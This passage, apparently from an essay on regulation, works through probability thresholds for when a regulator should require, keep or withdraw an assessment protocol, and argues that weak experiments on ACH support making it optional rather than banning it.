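In the worked example, the expected benefit and harm are equal when a protocol has a 44% chance of helping, so a regulator should keep any protocol with a higher chance. If the chance starts at 60%, a bad result justifies withdrawal if it is at least 1.9 times as likely from a harmful protocol as from a helpful one. Now suppose the possible harm is −80 a year, because a misleading protocol might lead a board to approve a catastrophic system. The regulator should then require the protocol only if it has at least an 89% chance of helping. To raise the chance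 from 60% to 89%, a good result would have to be 5.3 times as likely from a helpful protocol as from a harmful one.

Withdrawing a requirement is also a milder step than banning a protocol. The experiments on ACH are too weak to justify banning it, but an agency that required it could reasonably have made it optional while someone ran a larger trial.
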